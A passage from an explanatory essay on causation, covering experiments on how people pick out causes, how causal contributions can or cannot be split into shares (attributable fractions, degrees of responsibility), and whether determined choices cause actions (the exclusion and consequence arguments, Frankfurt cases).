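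In one round he drew coloured balls from A, B and D but not C. All but 51 people gave "A and B" the highest possible rating, and 171 gave D the lowest. Adding D to any other candidate lowered its rating. In Mackie's terms, A and B formed a minimal sufficient condition for the win, and D was superfluous.

In another round John drew four coloured balls. People gave pairs that completed one way of winning an average rating of 7.02, and pairs that mixed the two ways 4.90. Averaging the ratings of single draws wrongly predicts that people would prefer B and C as a pair, because these rare draws got the highest ratings singly. The models did not predict so strong a preference for pairs that completed one way of winning. The effect-size model put A and C above A and B, because D is nearly always coloured and so drawing C usually means winning. The average ratings in this round had a correlation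 of 0.45 with the effect-size model's predictions and −0.18 with the necessity-sufficiency model's. People seem to keep the two ways of winning separate. However, the balls in each winning pair were also the same colour, so part of the preference may have been visual.

The models did worst when people had to explain a loss. John loses if he draws at least one white ball from A or B and at least one from C or D. When he drew four white balls, the models predicted that people would select the common ones, from B and C, but people preferred the rare ones, from A and D. They also rated groups of three white balls (7.37) above pairs (6.25), although every group of three included a ball he did not need in order to lose. The models' predictions for this round correlated negatively with the ratings (−0.38 and −0.42).

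Konuk and colleagues suggest that the way people think about negated plurals may explain these results. "The boys didn't do their homework" normally means that none of them did it, not that at least one of them didn't. People may similarly judge explanations of a loss as if losing meant drawing a white ball from every urn, even though they know the rule. When the researchers added a parameter for this tendency, the correlations rose to 0.82 and 0.87. But they devised this explanation after the results had surprised them, and they call it tentative. Even with the extra parameter, only the effect-size model did better, on a measure that penalises complicated models, than a baseline that predicted the same rating for everything.

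An earlier experiment by Tobias Gerstenberg and Thomas Icard, which Woodward discusses, is also hard to explain. A ball goes through a gate only if two other balls both get past blockers. When the blockers stopped both balls, people were equally likely to choose either one as the reason for the failure, however often each blocker normally worked. The necessity-sufficiency model predicts they would choose the ball that usually gets stopped. If they had thought of failure as requiring both balls to be stopped, they should have chosen the ball that usually gets through. Perhaps people mix the two ways of thinking, but nobody yet has a good general account of how people explain why something did not happen.

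The results for wins are more secure. They show that people can select a pair of factors as the cause, rather than a single factor or the whole set of conditions, and that they sometimes prefer the pair to either factor alone and to a longer list.

### What selection is for

Woodward thinks that selection is too regular to be arbitrary and probably gives people information they want, perhaps about where to intervene. Someone who wants to start a fire in a forest where the leaves are nearly always dry should bring a lit match, not more leaves. If two diseases can each kill and one is much more common, someone who wants to prevent deaths should tackle the common one. These choices match abnormal inflation and abnormal deflation, respectively. Likewise, the receptionist could best avoid running out of pens by getting the professors to follow the rule.

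However, the match example assumes we want to produce the effect, while the disease example assumes we want to prevent it. To prevent a fire, we could remove either the match or the leaves. A defender can reply that the factor people select is at least as good a target as the other for either goal, but this holds only if both are equally easy to change. As Woodward notes, lightning is rare but hard to control. A forester who wants to prevent fires would do better to clear the leaves, yet people would still say the lightning caused the fire.

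Another possible purpose, which Woodward credits to the psychologist Patricia Cheng, is diagnosis. If either of two diseases would explain a patient's symptoms, a doctor who does not know which one the patient has should suspect the more common one. People may reason like this even when they know that both causes were present. The idea gives the right answer for the forest fire only if we assume that people replace the question of why there was a fire with the question of why there might have been none. A lack of lightning and a lack of dry leaves would each explain the absence of a fire, and a lack of lightning is much more common, so people select the lightning.

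Selection may also help people communicate. *Learning from explanations* reports that people who know how a situation works can infer from an explanation how normal the cited cause was. If a ranger told us that a fire started because there was oxygen in the air, we might guess that the air there normally has none.

These purposes can favour different answers. Suppose a malnourished person dies of an infection, and any of a dozen other infections could have killed them in the same way. If malnutrition is common and each infection is rare, the necessity-sufficiency model selects the infection, as a doctor filling in a death certificate probably would. But feeding people would save more lives than fighting each infection separately, so Woodward thinks there is a good case for selecting malnutrition. He knows of no experiment on what people would say. If he is right about the purpose of selection,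 selecting the infection could be a mistake even if everyone did it.

### Whether the evidence refutes egalitarianism

If the ratings in these experiments express people's beliefs about causes, and those beliefs are correct, then the professor, but not the assistant, caused the receptionist's problem, and egalitarianism is wrong about the ordinary concept of a cause. Bebb and Beebee point out that this would also threaten the view that causation is a natural relation, meaning one that does not depend on human interests. A department could then change who caused the shortage of pens by changing its policy, even if everyone behaved as before.

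An egalitarian could reply that selection is an error. Christopher Hitchcock and Joshua Knobe think that people select abnormal causes because they mainly consider alternatives in which things go normally, and that this habit is useful because it directs them to good interventions. Thomas Blanchard and Jonathan Schaffer accept this account but call the tendency a bias. Since the two sides agree about the psychology, experiments that confirm it will not settle which side is right.

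A study by Jana Samland and Michael Waldmann may help the egalitarian. A gardener forbids his two assistants to use a certain chemical because he has read that it can kill plants when combined with another. One assistant uses it anyway, the other uses the permitted chemical, and some plants dry up. People who read a description of how the chemicals work gave the disobedient assistant a higher causal rating. People who learned the same thing from slides showing what happened to plants with each chemical, both or neither rated the two assistants about equally. Bebb and Beebee argue that one group must have been wrong, since the situation was the same. But Samland and Waldmann thought the first group had taken the question to be about who was accountable, in which case both groups could be right.

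Egalitarians also reply that people believe every necessary factor was a cause but avoid saying so when it would mislead. For example, saying that the assistant caused the receptionist's problem suggests that the assistant did something wrong. Many experiments cannot rule out this explanation, because they ask about "the primary cause" or about only one person at a time.

The few experiments that address this reply have mixed results. Randolph Clarke and others described a car crash involving Greta, who had not broken any rule, and asked whether she was "one of the causes". They reminded some participants that there would have been no crash if she had not driven into the intersection. Only 38% of participants agreed, even slightly, that she was a cause. Wesley Buckwalter, by contrast, told people about a computer that deletes emails when two people are logged on, one of whom is breaking a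 rule. When the possible answers included "both", over 90% said that the emails disappeared because both people had logged on. Knobe and Fraser asked what a witness in another story would find appropriate to say and, separately, what the witness would believe. Their participants thought the witness would believe that the rule-breaker was the cause, even where it was more appropriate to mention the other person. This result counts against the egalitarian, but the study was very small. Bebb and Beebee conclude that the existing evidence is far from decisive.

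Woodward rejects the assumption that there is one ordinary concept of causation for the experiments to reveal. People ask different causal questions, and what is normal affects the answers to only some of them. Suzy's rock broke the bottle whether or not she had permission to throw it, and no matter how often she throws rocks. We have to know that both the lightning and the leaves mattered before we can select one of them. So there is good reason to think some causal judgments do not involve selection. But Woodward also expects that people would usually agree that the factor they did not select was a cause too, and the answers about Greta suggest that many would not.

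Lewis was therefore too quick to dismiss selection, because it follows patterns that researchers can study, and it may serve useful purposes. His claim that an effect has many equal causes still holds as a claim about what the effect depended on, though it may not match how everyone uses the word "cause". For example, someone who refuses to call the assistant a cause can still accept that the receptionist would have had a pen if the assistant had not taken one.

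## Whether causal contributions can be divided into shares

A possible compromise between calling one factor "the cause" and listing every factor is to say that each factor caused a percentage of the outcome. For example, lightning might have caused 60% of a forest fire and dry leaves 40%. Whether such percentages make sense depends on how the factors work together.

### Factors that add and factors that combine

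Suppose a farmer can fertilise a field, water it, do both or do neither. The table shows the harvest in tonnes.

| | No fertiliser | Fertiliser |
|---|---|---|
| **No extra water** | 10 | 13 |
| **Extra water** | 12 | 15 |

Fertiliser adds 3 tonnes to the harvest and water adds 2, whether or not the farmer also uses the other. Effects that are independent in this way are called additive. Together, fertiliser and water raise the harvest by 5 tonnes, so we can say that fertiliser caused 60% of the increase and water 40%. These percentages don't apply to the whole harvest. The other 10 tonnes needed seed, soil and sunlight, and we can't use the table to divide those tonnes among them.

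The forest fire works differently. In the next table, 1 means that a fire starts and 0 that it does not.

| | No dry leaves | Dry leaves |
|---|---|---|
| **No lightning** | 0 | 0 |
| **Lightning** | 0 | 1 |

Removing either the lightning or the leaves prevents the fire, so each factor gets 100%, which makes 200% in total. Adding only one of them produces no fire, so each gets 0%. If we add one and then the other, whichever comes second gets 100%.

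We could average over the two orders in which the lightning and the leaves can be added, and give each factor 50%. Game theorists use a rule of this kind, the Shapley value, to divide the gains from joint work. The rule treats the factors fairly, but neither the lightning nor the leaves produced half of the fire alone.

### One bird and a whole flock

The biologist Richard Lewontin, in *The analysis of variance and the analysis of causes* (1974, reprinted in 2006), made the same point with the example of two men building a wall. If both lay bricks, we can compare their contributions by counting the bricks each laid. But if one mixes the mortar and the other lays the bricks, comparing the volume of mortar with the volume of bricks would be absurd. Lewontin thought it even more absurd to say how many inches of a man's height came from his genes and how many from his environment.

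Geneticists usually ask a different question, which is what proportion of a trait's variation across a population is associated with genetic differences. They call this proportion heritability and estimate it by dividing up the variation with a statistical method called the analysis of variance. Lewontin argued that people who use this method to compare the causes of a trait are unknowingly comparing the causes of differences in it, which are not the same.

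Rothman and Greenland's *Causation and Causal Inference in Epidemiology* (2005) illustrates why this matters with the example of fowl that develop yellow shanks, or lower legs, only if they have certain genes and eat yellow corn. One farmer feeds yellow corn to several strains. Only one strain develops yellow shanks, so the farmer concludes that the trait is genetic. Another farmer keeps only that strain and feeds some of the birds yellow corn and the rest white corn. Only the birds fed yellow corn develop yellow shanks. An analysis of variance would attribute all the variation to genes in the first flock and to diet in the second, even though a bird with yellow shanks could have the same genes and diet on either farm, and so the same causes for the trait.

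For the same reason, heritability does not tell us how easily we could change a trait. Lewontin noted that a trait can have a heritability of 100% in one population and still change completely after a simple change in the environment. Removing a source of variation can even make a population more varied. Suppose two kinds of plant grow equally tall in mild weather, but one grows much taller in the heat. If most of them have been growing in mild weather, moving them all into a hot greenhouse removes the differences in temperature but makes their heights differ more.

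Lewontin thought the analysis of variance reflects how genes and environment work only if their effects are additive, like those of the water and the fertiliser. He thought scientists usually assumed that effects were additive without good evidence. He discussed an experiment in which Dobzhansky and Spassky measured how many fruit fly larvae of different genetic types survived at three temperatures. Many of the types changed rank as the temperature changed, which could not happen if the effects were additive.

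In *Apportioning causal responsibility* (1988), the philosopher Elliott Sober compared such cases with a particle that accelerates under both gravity and electricity. Physicists can tell which contributed more by examining that particle and its surroundings, because one law gives the force from its mass and another gives the force from its charge. But a geneticist has to compare an organism with others to divide up variation. The result describes the whole group and doesn't show how much each cause contributed in any one member.

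### Rothman's pies

In 1976 the epidemiologist Kenneth Rothman introduced a model that many medical researchers now use to think about combined causes. It represents each minimal sufficient set of conditions as a pie and each condition as a slice. The disease begins once any one pie is complete. A slice is therefore much like one of Mackie's INUS conditions. The same factor can be a slice of several pies.

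The slices of a pie need not act at the same time. Rothman and Greenland describe someone whose balance never recovers from a head injury and who falls on an icy path many years later, breaking a hip. The old injury, the ice, the person's shoes and the lack of a handrail may all belong to one pie. The hip would not have broken on that occasion without all of them. The size of a slice does not represent a share of the causation.

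People who inherit the gene variants that cause phenylketonuria cannot properly break down phenylalanine, a substance in most foods that contain protein. If they eat an ordinary diet as children, phenylalanine builds up and damages the brain. A special diet prevents most of the damage, and people without the variants can eat phenylalanine safely. Each case of brain damage needed both the variants and the phenylalanine, so 100% of cases are due to genes and 100% are due to diet. Many people consider the disease purely genetic because nearly everyone eats phenylalanine, while very few people have the variants.

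Epidemiologists call such a percentage an attributable fraction, the proportion of cases that would not have occurred without a given factor. Rothman and Greenland use an invented example with the following rates of head and neck cancer, in cases per 100,000 people per year.

| | Does not drink alcohol | Drinks alcohol |
|---|---|---|
| **Does not smoke** | 1 | 3 |
| **Smokes** | 4 | 12 |

Suppose these differences are entirely causal. If the people who both smoke and drink had never smoked, their rate would have been 3 instead of 12, so smoking accounts for 9 of every 12 cases, or 75%. If they had never drunk alcohol, their rate would have been 4, so alcohol accounts for 8 of every 12, or 67%. The two fractions total 142% because the cases that needed both factors count toward each. In the simplest breakdown that fits the rates, 1 of the 12 cases would have happened anyway, 3 needed only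 smoking, 2 needed only alcohol, and 6 needed both.

*Disease Attribution to Multiple Exposures Using Aggregate Data* avoids double counting by giving shares to kinds of pie instead of single factors, so the figures total 100%. On the simple breakdown, pies with smoking but not alcohol get 25%, pies with alcohol but not smoking 17%, pies with both 50%, and pies with neither 8%. We still cannot divide the 50% between smoking and alcohol.

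People who expect attributable fractions to total 100% can make serious mistakes. In the 1970s, scientists at the US National Institutes of Health proposed that workplace exposures caused as much as 40% of cancer. Some critics replied that smoking, diet, alcohol and other causes already accounted for most cases, leaving much less than 40% for work. Rothman and Greenland reject this argument, because the same case can depend on both smoking and asbestos. The 40% estimate may still have been too high, but the critics could not show this by subtracting the fractions for other causes from 100%.

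*What Does the Population Attributable Fraction Mean?* reports a similar argument about breast cancer. The major known risk factors have an attributable fraction of about 25%, and some researchers have inferred that the other 75% of the disease is unexplained. On Rothman's model, unknown factors may also have contributed to the first 25%, so they could have contributed to every case.

An attributable fraction also leaves out cases in which a cause was redundant. If smoking completes one causal pie just before another would have been completed, smoking causes the illness, but the person would have become ill at about the same time without it. The fraction is useful for estimating how many cases a health campaign could prevent, but it can underestimate how often a factor contributed.

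### Degrees of responsibility

Hana Chockler and Joseph Halpern proposed a measure in *Responsibility and Blame* (2004) that assigns some responsibility to redundant causes. A cause's degree of responsibility is 1/(k + 1), where k is the smallest number of other facts we would have to change before the outcome depended on that cause.

In the 11–0 vote, five of the other voters would have to switch sides before one person's vote decided the result, so k is 5 and each voter's degree of responsibility is 1/6. In a 6–5 vote, each vote on the winning side was decisive, so k is 0 and each of those six voters has a degree of 1. The degrees add up to 11/6 in the unanimous vote and 6 in the close one, so they are not shares of a whole.

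Chockler and Halpern defined a person's degree of blame as the degree of responsibility they should have expected before acting. Suppose ten marksmen fire at a prisoner, but only one of them has live bullets and nobody knows which. That marksman has a degree of responsibility of 1 and the others have 0, but all ten have a degree of blame of 1/10. Neither measure takes full account of intentions or of what else a person could have done, so neither is enough to determine who acted wrongly.

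The measure has some odd results, and Chockler and Halpern suggested that "degree of criticality" might be a better name. Someone who casts the only vote in a 1–0 election gets the same score as each winning voter in a 100–99 election, although a winner in the larger election might reasonably say that many others were responsible too. Halpern's *Cause, Responsibility, and Blame* (2014) considers a voter with one vote on the same side as a voter with 1,000. If the second voter could have split the 1,000 votes evenly, only that one change was needed to make the single vote decisive, so the first voter gets a score of 1/2.

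Braham and van Hees, in *Degrees of Causation*, propose a measure that produces shares. They start from the NESS test, count how often each factor is a necessary member of a sufficient set, and scale the counts to total 100%. The winning voters are all in the same position, so each gets 1/11 in an 11–0 vote and 1/6 in a 6–5 vote. Chockler and Halpern's measure gives each voter 1/6 in the 11–0 vote, because it measures how close each person's vote came to being decisive.

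In *Causal Contribution* (2016), by contrast, Alex Kaiserman denies that one thing can be more of a cause than another, but thinks that causes can contribute to an effect to different extents. Baron, Beebee and colleagues explain this with an analogy in *How Much Did Each of the Authors of This Paper Causally Contribute* (2025). If Alice and Bob surround a tree together, it makes no sense to say that Alice surrounded it more than Bob did, but she may have contributed more to surrounding it. For Kaiserman, a cause's contribution depends on how far it went towards making the whole set of causes sufficient for the effect.

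This disagrees with Chockler and Halpern's measure about simple shootings. The table shows what each account implies about one of the shooters.

| | One shooter | Two shooters, either bullet enough | Two shooters, both bullets needed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chockler and Halpern | 1 | 1/2 | 1 |
| Kaiserman | Full | Full | Partial |

Kaiserman argues that if either bullet was enough to kill, the second shooter does not reduce the first one's contribution. He warns against treating responsibility as a pie of fixed size, in which one person's slice shrinks whenever someone else gets one. If it were, a killer could reduce their own responsibility by bringing along an unnecessary second killer. This is a good objection to reading 1/6 as a voter's share of the moral responsibility, but a weaker one to Chockler and Halpern, who were measuring how close each vote came to being decisive.

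In Kaiserman's account, the size of a cause's contribution depends on what we treat as background. A lone shooter's bullet kills only if the victim is not wearing a bulletproof vest, but we call the shooter's contribution full because we treat the missing vest as background. If two shooters' bullets were both needed and we treated the second bullet as background too, the first shooter's contribution would also be full. Kaiserman accepts this and thinks that our views about what is normal usually determine the background when we are deciding who is responsible.

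Compensation does have a fixed total, which may be one reason people want to divide causation into shares. Suppose Suzy's and Billy's rocks hit Ned's $100 bottle together, and either would have broken it. Ned should not receive more than $100, but as Chockler and Halpern point out, American courts may let him recover the full amount from Suzy if Billy has no money. A court can therefore decide how much each person must pay without first deciding how much of the damage each one caused.

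### Whether causation comes in degrees

Baron and colleagues reject degrees of causation, at least for single events. They accept that it can be reasonable to blame one person more than another or to rank the sources of a river's pollution, but they think we can explain these practices without saying that one thing is more of a cause than another. In an example from Carolina Sartorio, three people each release ten litres of toxic liquid into a lake. All of the first person's liquid pollutes the lake, all of the second person's evaporates, and only one drop of the third person's remains. The first person is more to blame than the third because they caused more pollution, even if each was equally a cause of the pollution they added.

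This works well for the lake because amounts of pollution add up, like the effects of water and fertiliser. It works less well for deciding who killed the fish, since the fish either died or did not. We would then need another measure, and Baron and colleagues argue that the available ones conflict. Suppose lightning starts a forest fire while a careless smoker is nearby. Oxygen is more necessary than the lightning, because the smoker might have started a fire anyway. But the lightning comes closer to being sufficient, because forests always contain oxygen and seldom burn. Other philosophers have proposed ranking causes by how close they are in time to the effect, or by how much energy or other conserved quantity they transfer to it.

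Illari, Lagnado and Kleinberg (2026), in *Degrees of Token Causality*, reply that degrees can be useful even if there is no single correct way to measure them. One map of the influences on obesity contains 108 factors and about 300 links, so a list of everything that contributed would not help anyone decide what to do. They also dispute the suggestion that people who give graded answers in experiments are only reporting their confidence that something was a cause. In a 2022 study by Kevin O'Neill and others, some participants were completely confident that a business dumping waste was a weak cause of contamination. In other studies, people's ratings of team members closely matched a model based on Chockler and Halpern's measure.

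These results are good evidence that people think about causes in degrees, but weaker evidence that those degrees are shares of a total, since people also change their ratings when a cause becomes more common or involves breaking a rule. Illari and colleagues do not claim that the degrees are shares, and they agree with their opponents that degrees of causation cannot determine degrees of moral responsibility.

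The remaining disagreement is largely about whether to call these measures degrees of causation. Either way, a percentage means little until we know what it measures. Suppose someone with type 1 diabetes has low blood sugar after exercising, taking insulin and eating a small breakfast. A doctor who says the insulin was "80% of the cause" might mean that a normal dose would have prevented four-fifths of the drop, or that the dose alone would have caused four-fifths of it. If the insulin and the exercise strengthened each other's effects, the two statements could not both be true.

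## Agency and whether a determined choice causes the action

When we ask how much each voter contributed to a result, we assume that the voters voted by choice. Suppose Maya decides to support a proposal and raises her hand. It seems obvious that her decision caused her hand to go up, but some people think it could not have done so if determinism is true.

### The argument from sufficiency

Their argument goes roughly as follows:

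1. If determinism is true, the state of the world a thousand years ago, together with the laws of nature, was sufficient for Maya's hand to go up.
2. The real cause of an event is whatever was sufficient for it.
3. Maya's decision was not part of the state of the world a thousand years ago.
4. Her decision was therefore not the real cause of her hand going up.

The argument's weak point is the claim that the real cause is whatever was sufficient for the effect. The same ancient state was sufficient for the house fire, so the argument would also imply that the short circuit did not cause the fire. Hoefer's reasons for not treating determination as causation apply here too.

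Most of the accounts of causation discussed so far count her decision as a cause. It belonged to a set of conditions, including working nerves and a free arm, that was enough for her hand to go up, and the rest of the set would not have been enough without it. If she had decided against the proposal, her hand would have stayed down. Even Mill, who reserved the word "cause" for the whole set of conditions immediately before the effect, included the decision in that set. Taylor and Dennett would add that causal claims are mainly about what was necessary, and Anscombe would add that a cause need not be sufficient.

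The ancient state was enough to produce the action only because it led to the decision, so the decision was not redundant. Botting (2014), in *Consequence Arguments*, makes a similar point about a theory imagined by the philosopher Norman Malcolm, in which states of the nervous system are sufficient for every bodily movement. Malcolm concluded that beliefs, wants and intentions would then play no part in causing what we do. Botting replies that one set of conditions can be sufficient for a movement while a later link in the same chain is necessary for it. When a row of dominoes falls, the push on the first may be sufficient for the last to fall, but the last would have stayed up if someone had glued down a domino in the middle.

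Maya's decision would have had no effect if a machine had stimulated her arm muscles at that moment, raising her hand whatever she decided. The eighteenth-century philosopher Baron d'Holbach similarly compared everyone to a swimmer whom the current carries along whether or not he consents. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, compatibilists and incompatibilists widely agree that determinism does not imply that people's actions happen whatever they decide.

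### Whether people think determinism bypasses their choices

Eddy Nahmias and Dylan Murray call Holbach's kind of mistake "bypassing", because it treats the past as producing our actions without involving our decisions. They suspected that this mistake explains why many people say nobody in a deterministic world is free.

In a study published in 2010, about 250 students read one of several descriptions of a deterministic universe. Some descriptions said that, given what came before, each decision "had to happen". Others described a universe that keeps restarting from the same conditions under the same laws, so a woman called Jill steals the same necklace every time. The students then rated whether people in such a universe are free and responsible. They also rated other claims, including the claim that a person's decisions have no effect on what they end up doing.

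The two sets of ratings had a strong negative correlation (roughly −0.7). Students who agreed that decisions have no effect tended to deny that people in that universe are free and responsible, while most of those who disagreed thought that people there could be both. Nahmias and Murray concluded that many apparent incompatibilists have misunderstood determinism.

However, a correlation does not show which judgment comes first. David Rose and Shaun Nichols argued in 2013 that the data better fit the reverse order, in which people first judge that nobody in a deterministic universe is free and then infer that decisions make no difference. In 2014 Gunnar Björnsson also asked people whether earlier events affect actions by way of beliefs, desires and decisions. Many of those who seemed to accept bypassing agreed that they do, so they may not have meant literally that decisions have no effect.

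People may also misunderstand determinism in the opposite way. Thomas Nadelhoffer and others reported in 2020 that people who call determined agents free often imagine that these agents could still have decided differently in exactly the same circumstances. The studies are therefore weak evidence about whether most people are compatibilists, but better evidence that many find it hard to imagine a decision that is both determined and effective.

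### Laws, models and choices

Jenann Ismael, in *Causation, Free Will, and Naturalism*, argues that the worry about determined choices relies on an outdated idea of a cause as something that compels its effect. Like Russell, she points out that the laws of physics relate complete states of the world and have no built-in direction. They do not directly specify which local events cause which others.

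Like Woodward, Ismael thinks causal claims are about what would happen if we intervened. For example, a news programme might show a forecaster predicting rain and President Obama announcing new measures in Afghanistan. The rain may follow the forecast as reliably as the measures follow the announcement, but removing Obama would prevent the measures, while firing the forecaster would not prevent the rain.

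She compares the universe to a car engine. If nothing outside the engine could affect it, a single rule might let us calculate its state at one time from its state at any other. A mechanic also needs to know how the valves would respond if the camshaft turned faster. The mechanic can learn this by studying each part separately and varying what goes into it, which is harder once the parts are bolted together and constrain one another. The rule for the whole engine leaves this information out but does not contradict it.

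Maya's decision likewise belongs in several models. When she is deciding how to vote, she treats the decision as open and asks what would follow from each option. A psychologist studying the influence of upbringing treats the same decision as an effect. In a complete physical model of the universe, the decision would be fully determined. Ismael thinks these models are as compatible as views of a building from nearby and from far away, so the physical model cannot show that the decision was not a cause.

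This answers the argument from sufficiency, but it does not show that the decision was free. The mechanic also treats the camshaft's speed as variable, though the camshaft is not free. Ismael accepts that holding people responsible needs a separate defence. She quotes Galen Strawson's complaint that Dennett's similar view does not give us "ultimate, buck-stopping responsibility" for what we do. She answers that physics has already overturned our intuitions about space and time, and that our intuitions about freedom may have to change too. But anyone who thinks that people deserve blame only if they have ultimate responsibility will say that this abandons the kind of freedom at issue.

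Ismael also claims that the direction from cause to effect comes from our choice of which variables to treat as inputs. If so, the claim that Maya's decision moved her hand, rather than the other way round, is true only relative to a model. Ismael insists that there are still objective facts about what would change with what, once we specify what we are holding fixed. That may be enough for making decisions, but most people mean something stronger when they say they raised their hand because they decided to.

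### Whether the brain is the real cause

Another version of the argument replaces the remote past with the brain. The comparison with dominoes does not answer it, because the relevant brain state is not an earlier link that leads to the decision. It occurs at the same time and underlies the decision. The philosopher Jaegwon Kim developed what is now known as the exclusion argument:

1. Maya's decision depends on a state of her brain that is sufficient for her arm to move.
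2. If a physical state is sufficient for a movement, we should not add a separate mental cause.
3. Her decision was therefore not a cause of the movement.

List and Menzies (2017), in *My brain made me do it*, criticise this argument against free will. On their account, a cause must meet two conditions in situations relevantly like the actual one. The effect must occur if the cause does, and it must not occur if the cause does not. The exact pattern of activity in Maya's brain usually fails the second condition, because she could have made the same decision with a slightly different pattern. The next table gives a simplified example with four patterns.

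| Brain pattern | Maya's decision | Her hand |
|---|---|---|
| N1 (actual) | Support the proposal | Goes up |
| N2 | Support the proposal | Goes up |
| N3 | Oppose the proposal | Stays down |
| N4 | Oppose the proposal | Stays down |

If N1 had not occurred, N2 might have occurred instead, and Maya's hand would still have gone up. But if she had not decided to support the proposal, her hand would have stayed down. Her decision therefore made the difference, much as the pigeon pecked because the triangle was red, not because it was specifically scarlet.

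In *The Naturalistic Case for Free Will*, List applies this to experiments that Benjamin Libet and others published in 1983. They found that preparatory brain activity began before people were aware of intending to move. List replies that people can still abandon the movement after this activity begins, so the activity is arguably not what makes the difference. But this shows only that the activity doesn't guarantee the movement. It could still be one of the causes, just as a short circuit can be one of the causes of a fire without guaranteeing it.

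The table also shows a weakness in List and Menzies's argument. We could describe Maya's brain less exactly, as being in either N1 or N2. This broader physical state makes the same difference as her decision, so their test does not favour the mental description over every physical one. A defender could reply that the broader state is the decision, described in physical terms, in which case no physical cause has excluded a mental one.

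It also seems too strong to deny that N1 was a cause at all, since signals from those particular neurons moved her arm. A simpler response is to reject the second premise of the exclusion argument. The decision could not have occurred without some underlying brain state, so the two are not like two bullets that would each have killed a man alone. We can count both as causes without supposing that the movement was caused twice over.

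List thinks free will requires acting on goals and intentions, having alternatives to choose from, and causing one's actions through one's mental states. The argument about difference-making concerns only the last requirement, while the best-known argument for incompatibilism is about having alternatives.

### The consequence argument

Peter van Inwagen's consequence argument is that if determinism is true, our acts are consequences of the laws of nature and events in the remote past. Neither is up to us, so our acts are not up to us either.

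The formal version uses three sentences. H describes the complete state of the world at some time before there were any people, L states all the laws of nature, and P says that Maya raises her hand. N(P) means that P is true and that nobody has, or ever had, any choice about whether it is true. Van Inwagen also needs two rules:

- Alpha: if something is logically necessary, nobody has a choice about it.
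- Beta: if nobody has a choice about p, and nobody has a choice about whether q is true if p is, then nobody has a choice about q.

An example makes Beta plausible. If nobody has a choice about whether the sun explodes, and nobody has a choice about whether all life ends if it does, then nobody has a choice about whether all life ends. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy gives the argument in seven steps, which in words are:

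1. Necessarily, if H and L are true, P is true. (This follows from determinism.)
2. Necessarily, if H is true, then if L is true, P is true. (This restates step 1.)
3. N(if H, then if L then P). (By Alpha, from step 2.)
4. N(H). (Nobody has a choice about the remote past.)
5. N(if L, then P). (By Beta, from steps 3 and 4.)
6. N(L). (Nobody has a choice about the laws.)
7. N(P). (By Beta, from steps 5 and 6.)

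None of these steps involves causation, which van Inwagen called "a morass in which I for one refuse to set foot". So saying that Maya's decision caused her hand to go up does not answer the argument. If P is instead the proposition that she decided to raise it, the same steps show that nobody had a choice about her decision. Separating determinism from causation defeats the argument from sufficiency but does not affect this one.

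Thomas McKay and David Johnson showed in 1996 that the original Beta is invalid. It implies that if nobody has a choice about p, and nobody has a choice about q, then nobody has a choice about whether p and q are both true. Suppose nobody tosses a fair coin, though someone could have. Nobody had a choice about its not landing heads, because nobody could have made sure that it landed heads. The same is true of tails. But someone had a choice about its landing neither way, because they could have tossed it.

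Van Inwagen conceded the point and redefined N(p) to mean that p is true and nobody could ever have done anything such that, if they had done it, p might have been false. Somebody could have tossed the coin, and it might then have landed heads, so the counterexample no longer works. The main argument also works with the new definition, since it still seems that nothing Maya could have done might have made the remote past or the laws different.

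Botting objects that the argument relies on a more general kind of necessity, not on determinism or the past. If the laws gave an action a 70% chance instead of guaranteeing it, we would have no choice about that chance either. He also points out that a later state of a deterministic world fixes our present actions just as an earlier one does. But an incompatibilist can answer that we seem to have some choice about the future, so the premise corresponding to step 4 would be much less plausible.

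### What Maya could have done

David Lewis's reply uses his theory of counterfactuals. If Maya had kept her hand down, either the past or the laws would have been slightly different, as with the short circuit, but it doesn't follow that she was able to change the past or break a law. Lewis distinguished being able to break a law from being able to do something such that, if you did it, some law would have been broken. Maya needs only the second ability, since the law would have been broken shortly before her decision and she would not have caused that.

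Lewis's distinction shows that compatibilists don't have to credit people with magical powers. But we normally think the actual past limits what we can do. A person who never learned Finnish can't give a speech in it today, even though they could if their past had been different. Compatibilists therefore have to explain why some facts about the past limit our abilities while others, such as the exact state of the early universe, do not.

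On an older compatibilist view, "Maya could have kept her hand down" means that she would have done so if she had chosen to. Ordinary facts, such as a paralysed arm, would make this conditional false, but determinism would not. In *Mechanical Choices*, List (2022) objects that the conditional can also be true of someone whose addiction is too strong for them to choose to resist it. The legal philosopher Michael Moore adds a second condition, that the person would have chosen differently if they had wanted to badly enough. List replies that both conditionals can be true even when it was impossible for the person to do otherwise.

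List's own solution is that an agent can have several possible futures at the psychological level even if physics permits only one. The two-bit world shows how this might work. Suppose x is someone's psychological state and the pair (x, y) is the complete physical state. If x is 1 at time 0, the physical state may be (1, 0) or (1, 1). In the first case x will be 0 at time 1, and in the second it will still be 1. So x has two possible futures, even though the law for the pair is deterministic.

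*No Easy Compatibilism* (2025) replies that the agent is actually in only one of these physical states. In history A, for example, y is 0 at time 0, so x must be 0 at time 1. The paper compares List's agent to someone playing a video game in which two outcomes seem possible from the same position. If the hidden code settles which will happen, the player has no real alternative. We can say that both futures are open only if we let the physical past or the laws vary, as Lewis and other compatibilists already did.

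List could answer that decision theory and psychology need real alternatives to explain how people choose, and that good scientific explanations are our best guide to what is real. *No Easy Compatibilism* responds that these sciences require only options that are open as far as the agent knows. This seems right about much of decision theory. Maya can sensibly compare two ways of voting when she doesn't know which she will choose, even if her choice is already determined.

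The same paper criticises Scott Sehon, who argues that determinism concerns the causes of our behaviour, while free actions are those we can explain by their goals. If Jane goes to a café to meet a friend, we understand her action by knowing its purpose, and Sehon denies that this is a causal explanation. But if determinism is true, the remote past and the laws of nature still entail that Jane goes to the café. An incompatibilist can therefore accept everything Sehon says about explanation and still ask whether Jane could have stayed at home.

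### Freedom and the actual causes

Other compatibilists deny that responsibility requires alternatives. In 1969 Harry Frankfurt imagined someone called Jones who deliberates and makes a decision for his own reasons. Unknown to Jones, a powerful being called Black is ready to intervene if Jones is about to decide differently, but Black never has to. Jones seems as responsible as he would be without Black, although Black would apparently have prevented any other decision.

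Black is a backup cause, like the sultan's mother who stands ready with a second cannonball. Some critics of Frankfurt reply that Black's unused power puts Jones's ability to decide otherwise at risk but does not remove it. Others point out that Jones could at least have begun to decide differently, which would have forced Black to act.

Carolina Sartorio used such cases to develop a theory of freedom in her 2016 book *Causation and Free Will*. In her view, whether someone acts freely depends only on the actual causes of the action. If two people's actions have the same causal history, both act freely or neither does, even if someone like Black is watching only one of them. This avoids the consequence argument, because an action can have the right causes even if the agent had no alternative.

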